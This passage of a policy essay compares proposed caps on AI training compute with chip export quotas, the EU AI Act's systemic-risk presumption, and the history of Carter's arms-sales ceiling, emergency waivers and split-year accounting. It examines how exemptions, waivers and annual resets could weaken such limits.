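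The concession ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer cannot escape the duties attached to that threshold by publishing the model. A cap would need to be at least as strict, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's parameters.

### Quotas and exemptions in the AI Diffusion Framework

The clearest attempt in AI policy to combine quantity limits with exemptions was an American rule on chip exports, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, before most of the requirements were due to apply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

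The rule divided the world into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes them in detail. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, could import advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most countries were in between, each with a limit on how many chips it could import.

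Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were in the middle tier despite belonging to NATO, and so was Israel. CSIS infers that for the top tier, Washington also wanted partners whose export controls could stop chips from reaching China. This test is more demanding than Carter's treaty list, and probably better if the worry is that exempt actors will pass on what they receive. It also offended allies who thought they had earned better treatment.

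The rule measured chips by their total processing performance, but CSIS converts the limits into Nvidia H100s. The figures in the last column below are calculated using the chip speed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes in its examples, as if all the chips were used for one training run.

| Route for a middle-tier country | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
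| Small purchases without a licence, per buyer | 1,699 | 688 days |
| National allocation through 2027 | 49,901 | 23 days |
| Authorised company, by the end of 2025 | about 100,000 | 12 days |
| Authorised company, by the end of 2027 | about 320,000 | 4 days |

The small purchases did not count towards the national allocation, and buyers only had to notify the American government. This made buying chips easier for universities and ordinary businesses. But 30 buyers taking 1,699 chips each would together have imported more than their country's entire allocation without using up any of it. Officials would have had to work out from the notifications whether those buyers were really separate.

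An exemption can be small relative to a national quota but large relative to a per-run cap. A buyer with 1,699 chips would need about a week to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The national allocation only loosely limited individual training runs. According to CSIS, the rule was supposed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10²⁶ FLOP. A country that put its whole allocation in one place could have reached that figure in little over three weeks. The rule therefore needed its separate controls on where companies could train frontier models and on exports of the trained parameters.

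A middle-tier company could get far more chips than the standard national allocation if it met strict security requirements and cut its supply links with China. Four federal departments had to review each application. Even top-tier companies faced conditions when they expanded abroad. An American company with a general authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in top-tier countries, with no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. These conditions are a sensible way to stop an exempt company from using its exemption elsewhere.

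CSIS also worries that the quotas would shrink as chips improve, but they would have tightened only relative to countries that were free to keep buying. The national allocation would have bought about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which provide the same computing power as the 50,000 older ones.

Its objection to the open-source exemption seems stronger. The rule controlled exports of the parameters of advanced models trained on American-controlled chips, unless the developer published them. Unlike the EU's concession, this exemption applied even to the most advanced models, although there is little point in requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download. CSIS expected it to push middle-tier countries towards open models and perhaps towards China, which releases the most of them.

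### Exemptions in the proposed caps

A low cap needs more exemptions than a high one because it blocks more harmless work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's technical body could authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exempt developer could exceed the cap under supervision, or expect approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any exemption.

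The exemptions are meant to keep the benefits of specialised AI while halting progress towards superintelligence. But the term "medical technology" describes what a model is for, which reveals little about what else it can do. A company could train a broadly capable language model on a huge collection of text and sell it to hospitals. The draft provides some protection against this, because inspectors would see the code and data before a large run began and would allow only approved training methods. The exemption for other safe activities is harder to limit. The veto would stop an exemption that benefits only one of the two powers, but not one that both want.

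Aguirre would give specialised systems lighter liability rather than exemptions from the compute limits. He wants the limits to be hard and as unambiguous as possible so that countries can verify them. Developers would face the strictest liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once, while a system without one of those properties could qualify for ordinary liability. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under the rules that already apply to it.

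A cap without exemptions is simpler, but it is easier to adopt when the limit is as high as Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit probably won't prevent dangerous general AI unless it is quite low, so he adds liability and regulation. A drafter can therefore choose a low cap with exemptions that someone has to police, or a high cap that allows more risk.

Safety research is perhaps the most sympathetic case for an exemption. Researchers may need powerful models to study how such models fail, and some AI companies hope that AI will eventually do much of the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the early systems might be too weak to solve the hard problems, and building more capable ones would create the danger that the research was meant to prevent. Their draft mentions only safety evaluations, a narrower category. Even evaluations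 can be risky, because an evaluator who trains a model further to test whether it can learn a dangerous skill may produce one that has it.

Governments would probably want an exemption for their own projects. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't include one. Each country promises not to conduct or allow a training run above the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which also bound the governments themselves. An exemption for state projects would protect military secrets and might make the agreement easier to sign. But each side would have to assume the other was using it, and the race would continue in government laboratories.

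One way to avoid that race is to exempt a single project that governments share. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would send all frontier AI development through one international body, as Aguirre describes it. Research could continue without competition, and inspectors would have one place to watch. Aguirre would support this plan too but thinks it needs more political will than his own. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such systems safe. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions. Who controls the international body also matters, because it would own models that nobody else could legally match.

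*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which "authorized actors" could operate very large groups of chips. This might mean only that trustworthy companies could use them to run permitted programs. If authorisation also let those companies train above the cap, it would be an exemption for particular actors, and its effect would depend almost entirely on who received it.

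Some exemptions exist mainly because enforcement is difficult. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one, and smaller groups are harder to find. Groups larger than 16 may also be hard to find, since Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. An owner of 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore forbids owners to link several exempt groups or to move chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

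The draft exempts existing models for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so no government could realistically stop people from using them. The draft instead limits further training of these models, but inspectors can check this only on chips they know about.

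## Deciding waivers case by case

No list of exemptions covers every case that deserves one, so most limits also let somebody grant waivers. The result depends largely on who has to prove what, and on what the person deciding stands to lose by refusing. *Promising Restraint*, a University of Oslo history thesis (Langvandslien, 2004), describes how President Carter promised to make arms transfers the exception and to put the burden of justification on a sale's advocates instead of its opponents.

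### Exceptions under Carter's directive

The directive, as the State Department published it, gave two grounds for an exception. Carter could personally approve one in "extraordinary circumstances", or he could determine that a friendly country needed advanced weapons to offset "quantitative and other disadvantages" and so maintain a regional balance. On either ground, he could lift any of the directive's controls, including the dollar ceiling and a ban on selling new weapons that American forces had not yet deployed. The directive set no deadline for his decision and did not require him to publish his reasons.

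"Extraordinary circumstances" is hardly a test, since the president decides what qualifies. Regional balance at least refers to something others can check, such as how many aircraft a country's neighbours have. But a sale that restores the balance for one country may upset it for another. In 1978 Carter approved a package of aircraft for Egypt, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which Langvandslien counts among Carter's most controversial foreign policy decisions of that year. His offer of AWACS radar aircraft to Iran a year earlier also caused heated debate. Top officials reviewed large sales like these in full.

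Officials could often avoid needing an exception by deciding that a rule did not apply. The directive left "region" and "significantly higher combat capability" undefined, and Langvandslien sees such vague terms as possible ways around the rules. In October 1977 the State Department opposed selling Singapore the I-Hawk air-defence missile because it considered it a newly developed advanced system. The Pentagon replied that the missile was ten years old, and its view prevailed.

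A similar dispute arose over the directive's ban on producing "significant" American weapons abroad. Indonesia wanted to make M-16 rifles and Singapore wanted to make M-203 grenade launchers. The State Department considered both significant because the arms-export regulations listed them as such. Michael Armacost, on the National Security Council staff, called them "minor league weapons". The government later licensed the production of small arms like these.

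The Pentagon and Armacost may well have been right about these weapons. But an interpretation can loosen a limit more than an exception does, because it applies to every later buyer and nobody records it as a waiver. A compute regulator would face the same problem. If it decided that generating synthetic data did not count as training, for example, many developers could exceed the cap in practice without applying for permission.

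### How officials handled 50 requests

GAO examined 50 arms requests that the executive branch had approved or rejected since Carter announced his policy, and Fasick included the findings in his testimony. The auditors followed each request from the first sign of interest to a definite yes or no. They focused on non-industrialised countries and deliberately included some repeat purchases. They also interviewed officials and studied how each department reviewed requests.

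The executive branch withheld many documents and stopped many officials from discussing individual decisions. It argued that the process could not work in public, or if officials expected outsiders to criticise their advice afterwards. Confidentiality probably makes advice more candid, but it also meant GAO saw only part of the evidence. Because the auditors chose some cases deliberately rather than at random, their study explains how approvals came about better than it shows how common each pattern was.

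Their main finding was that each step of the talks made approval more likely. In one case, an American military team briefed a foreign government on a weapon, a senior official accepted an invitation to watch a demonstration, and another received a special briefing. The second official then asked American personnel in his country to help with a report for his superiors. They drafted its terms of reference, carried out the study and concluded that only this weapon met the country's needs. Washington formally considered the request only after the country had asked for a specific number of the weapons. By then, the country had been getting encouraging responses for more than two years, and Washington approved the sale.

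Officials routinely said that such steps did not commit the United States to sell, but Fasick doubted that anybody took this seriously. Carter had partly anticipated the problem, and his directive required policy-level approval from the State Department before any briefing or site survey that might promote a major sale. But diplomats and officers abroad were unsure how to apply the policy, partly because they also had instructions to advise foreign buyers.

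Past sales also created pressure to approve new ones. One country that had bought several American ships in the early 1970s wanted equipment for a large number of smaller ones. Officials treated the earlier sale as a precedent and said the new ships would replace older vessels that had supported the ones already sold. Some suggested that the United States might have to buy back the earlier ships if it refused. The new ships were ten times as capable as those they replaced, but reviewers paid little attention to this.

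Officials also disliked saying no, so they preferred to persuade a country not to make a formal request or, if that failed, to defer the answer. In 1976 a foreign military asked for an item that the United States released only to NATO members. The embassy persuaded the State Department to reply that the item was not currently available but might be later, and the country asked again. Sometimes a counteroffer worked better. One country that had failed several times to obtain jet aircraft eventually accepted a purely defensive alternative, but another refused a less capable substitute and got the system it wanted.

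Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that they would lose credibility if they "cried wolf" over every request, so they strongly opposed only selected sales. This was a reasonable strategy for a small agency whose colleagues were trying to reach a consensus, but it meant that a sale could pass without strong opposition because the agency was saving its influence for a worse one.

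The State Department was formally in charge, but the Defense Department often had the advantage because it knew more about the weapons. State officials suspected that a Defense study of two defensive systems favoured the more sensitive one. They considered doing their own study but lacked the technical expertise, and they also rejected hiring a contractor. The Defense study led to the sale of the more sensitive system. In another case, the State Department refused a country advanced electronic equipment for its aircraft, but State officials did not know that the purchase contract included the modifications needed to install it later.

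GAO wanted officials to judge arms sales requests against criteria set in advance for each country. According to GAO's *Opportunities To Improve Decisionmaking and Oversight of Arms Sales* (1979), the State Department accepted that the policy needed more detailed criteria but thought they would reduce its flexibility. The auditors found that the political or military concerns of the moment strongly influenced individual decisions.

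Similar pressures would probably affect waivers from a compute cap. A developer may have ordered chips and hired staff before applying, and regulators may have spent months discussing its safety plan. A refusal would waste a lot of money and work. If the regulator had already allowed another company to train at three times the cap, the applicant could also complain of unfair treatment. And a regulator that relied on developers for technical analysis would be in much the same position as the State Department.

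### Waivers of limits in law

The Arms Export Control Act limited military grants, credits and guaranteed loans for African countries to $40 million a year, not counting training. The president could waive the limit if he determined that doing so was important to American security and promptly told Congress.

In 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter to waive the ceiling. In the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, he wrote that it had "ceased to be a realistic limitation" and that presidents had waived it "successively in recent years". Planned financing for seven countries came to about $108.5 million, or 2.7 times the limit. Financing for Morocco and Tunisia alone would have exceeded it. Congress had declined to repeal the ceiling the previous year but had approved the higher spending, so Vance thought Congress should expect another waiver. He also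 needed the money quickly, partly for payments on weapons the countries had already ordered.

By this stage the ceiling mainly required paperwork. Congress could keep the limit to express its disapproval of arming Africa while still paying for programmes that exceeded it. Waivers for Egypt are now similarly predictable. In October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio released $320 million in military aid that Congress had made conditional on human rights. The Associated Press, in *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (2026), described such waivers as routine under both parties. Requiring an annual waiver may still give critics a chance to object, but it does not limit spending if everyone knows the waiver will be granted.

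Other waivers in American arms law use different tests.

| Waiver | Test | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa ceiling | "Important" to US security | Report to Congress and, normally, publication |
| Emergency waiver of congressional review | An emergency requires an immediate sale in the national security interest | Detailed written justification to Congress |
| Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, for sales | "Vital" to US security | Consultation with Congress and written justification beforehand; at most $750 million in cash sales a year |

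*Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Blanchard, Sharp and Thomas, 2019) explains that Congress chose "vital" as a higher standard but did not define it. Congress did not define "emergency" either. Section 614 can override many more laws than the emergency waiver can, but unlike that waiver, it has dollar limits, which restrict the harm a generous interpretation could do.

That waiver removes a review period of 30 days for most large sales, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other partners. Congress included it after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when the United States had to send weapons to Israel quickly. Presidents used it only occasionally at first. After its use for North Yemen in 1979, Congress began to require a written justification. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) lists the uses from 2019 to March 2026, and the table adds one from May.

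| Date | Buyers | Sales covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers worth more than $8 billion |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel | Two sales of tank and artillery ammunition |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for air-defence missiles; three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
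| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs |
| March 19, 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | Radars, missiles, aircraft munitions and support |
| May 1, 2026 | Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Air-defence missiles and guided rockets |

The arms sales made under emergency waivers have grown in value. The two sales of December 2023 were worth just over $250 million, and the Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* still described the authority as rarely used. The Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025) puts the munitions in the next waiver for Israel at about $4 billion. The sales of March 19, 2026 comprised 11 packages worth $23 billion, according to Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*, and the administration had not formally submitted some of them to Congress before it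 declared the emergency.

The size of the May 2026 waiver, apparently the latest, is disputed. The State Department put it at nearly $9 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put it at more than $25 billion. The notices to Congress, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, support a figure well above the department's, since the sales to Bahrain, Israel and Kuwait alone total $14.4 billion. The department probably left out additions to older sales, because its list of buyers omitted Bahrain, whose only item was such an addition.

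The largest item was also an addition to an earlier sale. In 2020 the government had notified Congress of an $800 million sale to Kuwait that included 84 Patriot missiles. The new notice added 1,000 missiles and $9.3 billion, more than twelve times the yearly limit under section 614. The emergency declaration also covered any later changes to the cost or quantity of the sales, and a waiver worded this way can keep growing after officials have made the decision.

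The administration had a serious reason to act quickly. Iran had attacked all five countries with missiles and drones, and several of them were using Patriots to defend themselves. But in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks calls out Trump admin for abusing emergency authorities to bypass Congress*, Meeks argued that only one of the sales contained anything ready for immediate export. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* reported that manufacturers had often not yet built the weapons. An early order might secure a place in the production queue, but a 30-day delay for review matters much less if delivery takes years.

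Congress has struggled to block these waivers. In 2019 both houses passed three resolutions against the emergency sales, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Opponents usually do worse. Libnanews reports in *Weapons in Israel* that in April 2026 senators who opposed sales of bulldozers and bombs to Israel lost procedural votes by 40 to 59 and 36 to 63.

The possibility of a waiver also weakens the normal procedure. In September 2026 Meeks withheld his approval from a $2.8 billion sale of 40,000 bombs to Israel. Administrations have usually respected such informal holds. *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) said his objection would probably make little difference because Rubio could declare another emergency.

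### Contesting the EU's presumption

With no compute cap in force, the closest existing procedure to a waiver is the one for contesting the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. Under Article 52, it works as follows for a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP:

1. It notifies the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will do so.
2. With the notification, it may submit evidence that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics.
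3. The Commission assesses the evidence, with no fixed deadline. If the evidence is insufficient, the Commission rejects it and the extra duties apply.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models that it classifies as posing systemic risk.

If the Commission instead designates a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

The developer bears the burden of proof, as the advocates of an arms sale did under Carter's policy. If the Commission errs in the developer's favour, it can correct the mistake fairly easily by designating the model later. As of early December 2026, no decision on a developer's evidence appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the Commission is.

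Under a cap, the waiver decision would have to come before training. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts. This would suit a waiver system better than notice after the threshold is crossed, although developers would already have some money at stake.

A forecast gives a rough idea of the caseload. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total computing power used for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They expected 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306, up from about 30 in April 2025. That would add 135 models in about 3.7 years, an average of about 37 a year, or 20 to 75 across the interval. The yearly number should rise over time, so the caseload would start below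 this average and later exceed it.

The Commission could have fewer or more cases than these figures suggest. The EU does not regulate models that developers offer only outside the EU, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count. But companies that substantially modify a model could add to the total. No public count from late 2026 appears good enough to test the forecast.

If one developer in ten contested the presumption, the Commission would have about four cases a year. Under a cap at the same level, all of the 37 would need a waiver, or about one every ten days. Some developers would give up without applying, but others might apply for models they would never have built, since an application costs far less than a training run. Even so, a regulator would have many fewer cases than American officials had under Carter. Langvandslien notes that they decided thousands of arms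 requests a year and that lower-level staff handled most of them. A compute regulator could examine each case closely if it had enough technical staff.

### Limiting a sum and limiting a maximum

Carter's ceiling limited the total value of sales. If officials allow extra sales worth *w* on top of a ceiling *C*, the total becomes *C* + *w*. An extra $100 million would have raised the first ceiling's total by 1.2 percent.

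A per-run cap limits the size of the largest training run. If the cap is *K* and a regulator grants waivers for larger runs *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the largest legal run is max(*K*, *r*₁, *r*₂, …). This is the size of the largest run granted a waiver, however many other applications the regulator refuses.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and ten developers apply for waivers. Nine want to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and one wants to use 10²⁶. The regulator could approve the nine smaller runs or only the large one.

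| | Approve the nine smaller runs | Approve only the large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications refused | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total compute above the cap | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest run | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

Both choices exceed the cap by the same total amount. A regulator that approves only the large run refuses 90 percent of applicants and looks much stricter, but it allows a run five times as big. If the cap is meant to prevent the most capable models, this is the worse result.

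A mistake is also harder to reverse. Congress can stop an arms sale by law at any time before delivery, and a regulator could halt a training run before it finished. Once the model is trained, its developer can delete the files, but somebody may have copied them, and other models may already have learned from its outputs. Fasick similarly argued that the United States could neither take back nor effectively control military know-how after releasing it.

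The first-supplier rule in Carter's policy worked in the same way. Once he had made an exception for one country, selling the same advanced weapon to its neighbour would no longer have been the first sale in the region. A single exception, however small the sale in dollars, could therefore remove the rule's protection for the whole region.

The number of waivers still matters under a per-run cap. Suppose, for illustration, that each waived run had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous model. Then 37 runs in a year would have a 31 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁷). Several companies with equally powerful models may also be more dangerous than one, because each could lose control of its model or have it stolen.

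People who favour a shared project, such as Miotti and colleagues, could use this to argue that one supervised run may be safer than many separate ones. On the same illustrative numbers, ten separate runs would have a 9.6 percent chance of producing at least one dangerous model. One large run would be safer if careful supervision kept its risk below that figure.

The comparison is valid only if the large shared run replaces the others. If the others are also above the cap, the regulator can refuse them and allow the shared run instead. But runs below the cap are legal without a waiver, so allowing the shared run would add its risk to theirs unless their developers agreed to stop. Somebody would also have to estimate the risk of the shared run before it began, when nobody had tested a model of that size.

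## Timing: annual limits, deadlines and work that spans them

After approving a sale or a training run, officials have to decide which year's limit it counts against. That decision largely determined whether Carter met his first ceiling on arms sales. A sale counted when the buyer signed the letter of offer, and the fiscal year began on October 1, so a sale signed on that day instead of September 30 counted against the next year's limit.

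### How the Pentagon ran the ceiling

The foreign buyer chooses when to sign, so if officials had counted only signed agreements, several large signatures in September could have pushed the total over the ceiling with no time left to correct it. Permanently setting aside money for every offer would have made officials refuse some sales to make room for others that never happened.

The Pentagon's March 1978 manual on arms sales dealt with this by running the ceiling much like a bank balance. It set up three accounts, in which officials recorded sums as reserved, committed or accepted. In the manual's example, an account starts at 7,000. Officials reserve 500 for a possible sale, which leaves 6,500 for others. The buyer then accepts an offer worth 480, so the unused 20 goes back into the account, leaving 6,520.

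Officials also gave some offers a last date for signing and others a first date. An offer not signed by its last date lapsed automatically. A last date of September 30 would keep a sale from counting toward the next year's ceiling, and a first date of October 1 would keep it from counting toward the current year's. Officials thus regained much of their control over when a sale was signed, though the buyer still decided whether to sign.

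At the start of each year, senior officials were to list the known and possible sales "for that year and beyond", rank them for the president and update the list every month. Brzezinski told Carter that the list would "force the bureaucracy to think in terms of trade-offs" whenever a new request arrived. The list also made it easy to postpone a sale, since it already covered later years.

Some of the arms sales in the ceiling's first year were already under way before the ceiling existed. In *Managing the Arms Transfer Program in FY 1978*, Brzezinski asked for a summary of offers that buyers had not yet signed, sales that had been through Congress and sales that were close to approval. Carter counted unsigned offers against the ceiling, so honouring them left less room for new sales.

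Anyone who expects a limit to be based on this year's activity has a reason to hurry business into this year. The ceiling on arms sales in fiscal 1978 was set 8 percent below a baseline from the year before. Early in fiscal 1978, Iran signed for its AWACS radar aircraft, worth about $1.2 billion. If Iran had signed before October 1, 1977, the sale would have raised the baseline from $9.3 billion to about $10.5 billion, and the ceiling by about $1.1 billion. The sale also wouldn't have counted against the 1978 ceiling, so officials would have had about $2.3 billion more for other sales that year. They don't seem to have timed the Iranian sale for this purpose, since they would then have wanted an earlier signature.

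### Reaching the ceiling

According to Carter's figures at the American Presidency Project, arms transfers in fiscal 1978 ended about $11 million, or roughly 0.1 percent, below the ceiling. Foreign governments decided when to sign most of these agreements, so officials are unlikely to have come that close by luck.

Ernest Graves, who administered the ceiling during its first year, later explained to an interviewer, "We had to time everything so that we reached the ceiling." His wording suggests that officials treated the ceiling as an amount to use in full, although Carter had meant it as a maximum. Graves called the policy "an unsound proposition from the word go", so he might have exaggerated how badly it worked. However, he had little reason to invent the timing, since he was describing his own job.

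The manual supports his account. When sales neared the limit, officials had to consider whether a buyer could wait until the next fiscal year to sign, and whether to split a programme between years. Either step might be sensible for a single sale, but if officials do it often, each new year begins with a queue of sales that didn't fit under the previous year's limit.

Graves did not name the sales that officials hurried or held back, so it is hard to say how many moved across October 1. It was also uncertain whether the total had stayed below the ceiling, because the $11 million margin was far smaller than the $594 million error that GAO had found in the previous year's accounts.

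### The Saudi F-15 sale

The best-documented case of splitting is the sale of F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia, part of the 1978 Middle East aircraft package. JTA's *U.S. to Provide Israel, Egypt, Saudi Arabia with Fighter Planes* reports that when the administration announced the package, Secretary of State Vance promised that the sales would be "within the dollar value ceiling". The promise was hard to keep, because at Brzezinski's highest estimate the package alone would have used up all the room under the ceiling for new weapons.

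In *Middle East Arms Sales Statement on Senate Action Approving the Sales*, Carter (1978) welcomed the May 15 Senate vote that let the package proceed. Officials then had four and a half months to fit the sales under the ceiling. Congress had approved the Saudi F-15s at an estimated $2.5 billion, but officials counted only $1.5 billion in fiscal 1978 and left the rest for later years. Fasick told Congress that the administration had met its ceiling by "mortgaging the future" and that such splitting of sales was now common.

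The table compares the official count with one that includes the whole Saudi sale, if everything else had stayed the same.

| | Sale split between years | Sale counted in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi F-15s in fiscal 1978 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| All sales under the ceiling | $8.54 billion | $9.54 billion |
| Compared with the ceiling | $0.01 billion below | $0.99 billion above |
| Compared with the $9.3 billion baseline | About 8 percent below | About 3 percent above |

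If everything had been counted, Carter's 8 percent cut would have been an increase. The postponed $1 billion also had to be counted in some year. If officials counted all of it in fiscal 1979, it would use up 12 percent of that year's ceiling and exceed the $733 million Carter had just cut from it.

The split has a reasonable defence. A manufacturer builds and delivers fighters over several years, and the buyer pays over several years too. If every dollar eventually counts against some ceiling, splitting a sale doesn't change the total over the whole period. It might even describe the flow of weapons better than a large figure in the year of signature.

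But Carter's ceiling was supposed to limit new commitments, and in practice the United States had committed itself to the whole sale in 1978. Officials managing the later ceilings would have had almost no choice about the remaining $1 billion, because the United States could hardly have sold Saudi Arabia three-fifths of an aircraft programme and then refused the rest because the 1979 allowance had run out.

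The defence also assumes that later ceilings will exist. Reagan ended the yearly limit in July 1981, so any part of a sale that officials had postponed beyond that point never counted against any limit. A government that has postponed amounts to future years may find it convenient to abolish the limits for those years.

Brzezinski's rule on additions to a sale still let officials spread a large programme over several years. They could have prevented the F-15 split by counting the full value approved by Congress toward the ceiling for the year of the first signature. Carter would then have had to cut other sales by $1 billion or openly grant an exception.

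### Training runs that cross a reset

A per-run cap doesn't reset each year, so a developer gains nothing by waiting for January. Resets matter if a regulator also sets an aggregate ceiling, such as a limit on each developer's yearly compute or on the total compute it allows under waivers. The largest training runs take long enough to cause the same problem as the F-15s.

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that training achieves 40 percent of the rated speed. The calculation is:

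- Speed: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
- One day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips perform about 3.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.
- A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days.
- A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 289 days.

The longer run fits inside one calendar year only if it starts by mid-March. If developers started runs on random dates, almost four in five of the longer runs would cross January 1, compared with about one in twelve of the shorter ones.

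Suppose a developer has a yearly allowance of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and starts a 10²⁷ FLOP run on July 1. It ends in mid-April. Whether the run is legal depends on when the regulator counts the compute.

| When the compute counts | First year | Second year | Within the allowance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start of the run | 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | No |
| As the developer uses it | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
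| At completion | 0 | 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

Counting compute as the developer uses it seems the most natural method, since it matches electricity bills and cloud providers' records, but it repeats the F-15 problem. Splitting the fighter sale changed the accounts but not the number of aircraft. Similarly, the developer ends up with a single model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP, although neither year's total exceeded 7 × 10²⁶. A developer that can split a run between two allowances can build a larger model than either would permit alone.

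Counting compute at completion gives the regulator an accurate figure, but too late, because the model already exists. It is also unclear when a run is complete, since developers save copies of a model during training and people can use those copies. A company could put off completion indefinitely while selling access to the latest copy.

Counting a run's compute at the start lets the regulator refuse the run before training begins. But the figure is an estimate, and the developer may use less compute than planned or abandon the run. The Pentagon's method of reserving and returning money would handle this fairly well. The regulator could reserve 10²⁷ FLOP when it approves the run and return whatever the developer doesn't use. A developer that needs more than the reserved amount should have to stop and apply again, because otherwise developers would request too little.

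The regulator should probably copy the expiry dates too. Without a deadline, a developer might collect approvals early and save them. An approval becomes more valuable over time because algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that waits a year to use an approval for 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the approval was granted. An approval should therefore lapse if training doesn't begin within a few months, and the developer should also have to finish the run by a fixed date.

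A cap on each training run is still needed. If it counts all the compute used to make the finished model, regardless of the year, a developer cannot train a larger model by waiting for the annual limit to reset. The annual limit then only has to restrict the total amount of large-scale training.

### Buying and training before a deadline

People who know in advance when a cap takes effect can prepare for it. With 60 days' notice, a developer using the same 100,000 chips could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training before the cap starts. That is about 20 times the cap that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose and about 200 times the one in the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

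The agreement might take one or two years to come into force. The same developer could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one year or 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two, and both figures exceed the highest of the four proposed caps. Because the agreement exempts existing models, a longer negotiation would leave larger models in use.

A developer could also use the notice period to stockpile synthetic data generated by its largest model, then train smaller models on that data once the cap was in force.

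Buyers of AI chips have already behaved in this way. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. They expected only about $1 billion of the chips that year. In October the US government tightened the controls with 30 days' notice, but within a week officials told Nvidia to apply the new rule to its main AI chips immediately, which put the remaining $4 billion of orders at risk.

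The controls applied to shipments, so an order placed before the deadline did not protect a buyer who was still waiting for delivery. The same happened in April 2025, when Washington began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China under the earlier controls. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter from before the requirement took effect, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. Some of the early buying may have been to meet ordinary demand rather than to stockpile.

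A compute regulator could similarly shorten the notice period or apply a temporary limit from the day it announces the cap. Developers would then have less time to rush through training runs before the cap takes effect, but also less time to object to a badly drafted rule. A temporary limit set at the compute used to train the largest existing models might be a good compromise. Developers could continue their ordinary work while the regulator consulted them, but could not use the delay to train a larger model. The regulator would first need reliable figures for how much compute the largest models used.

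### What to do with work already under way

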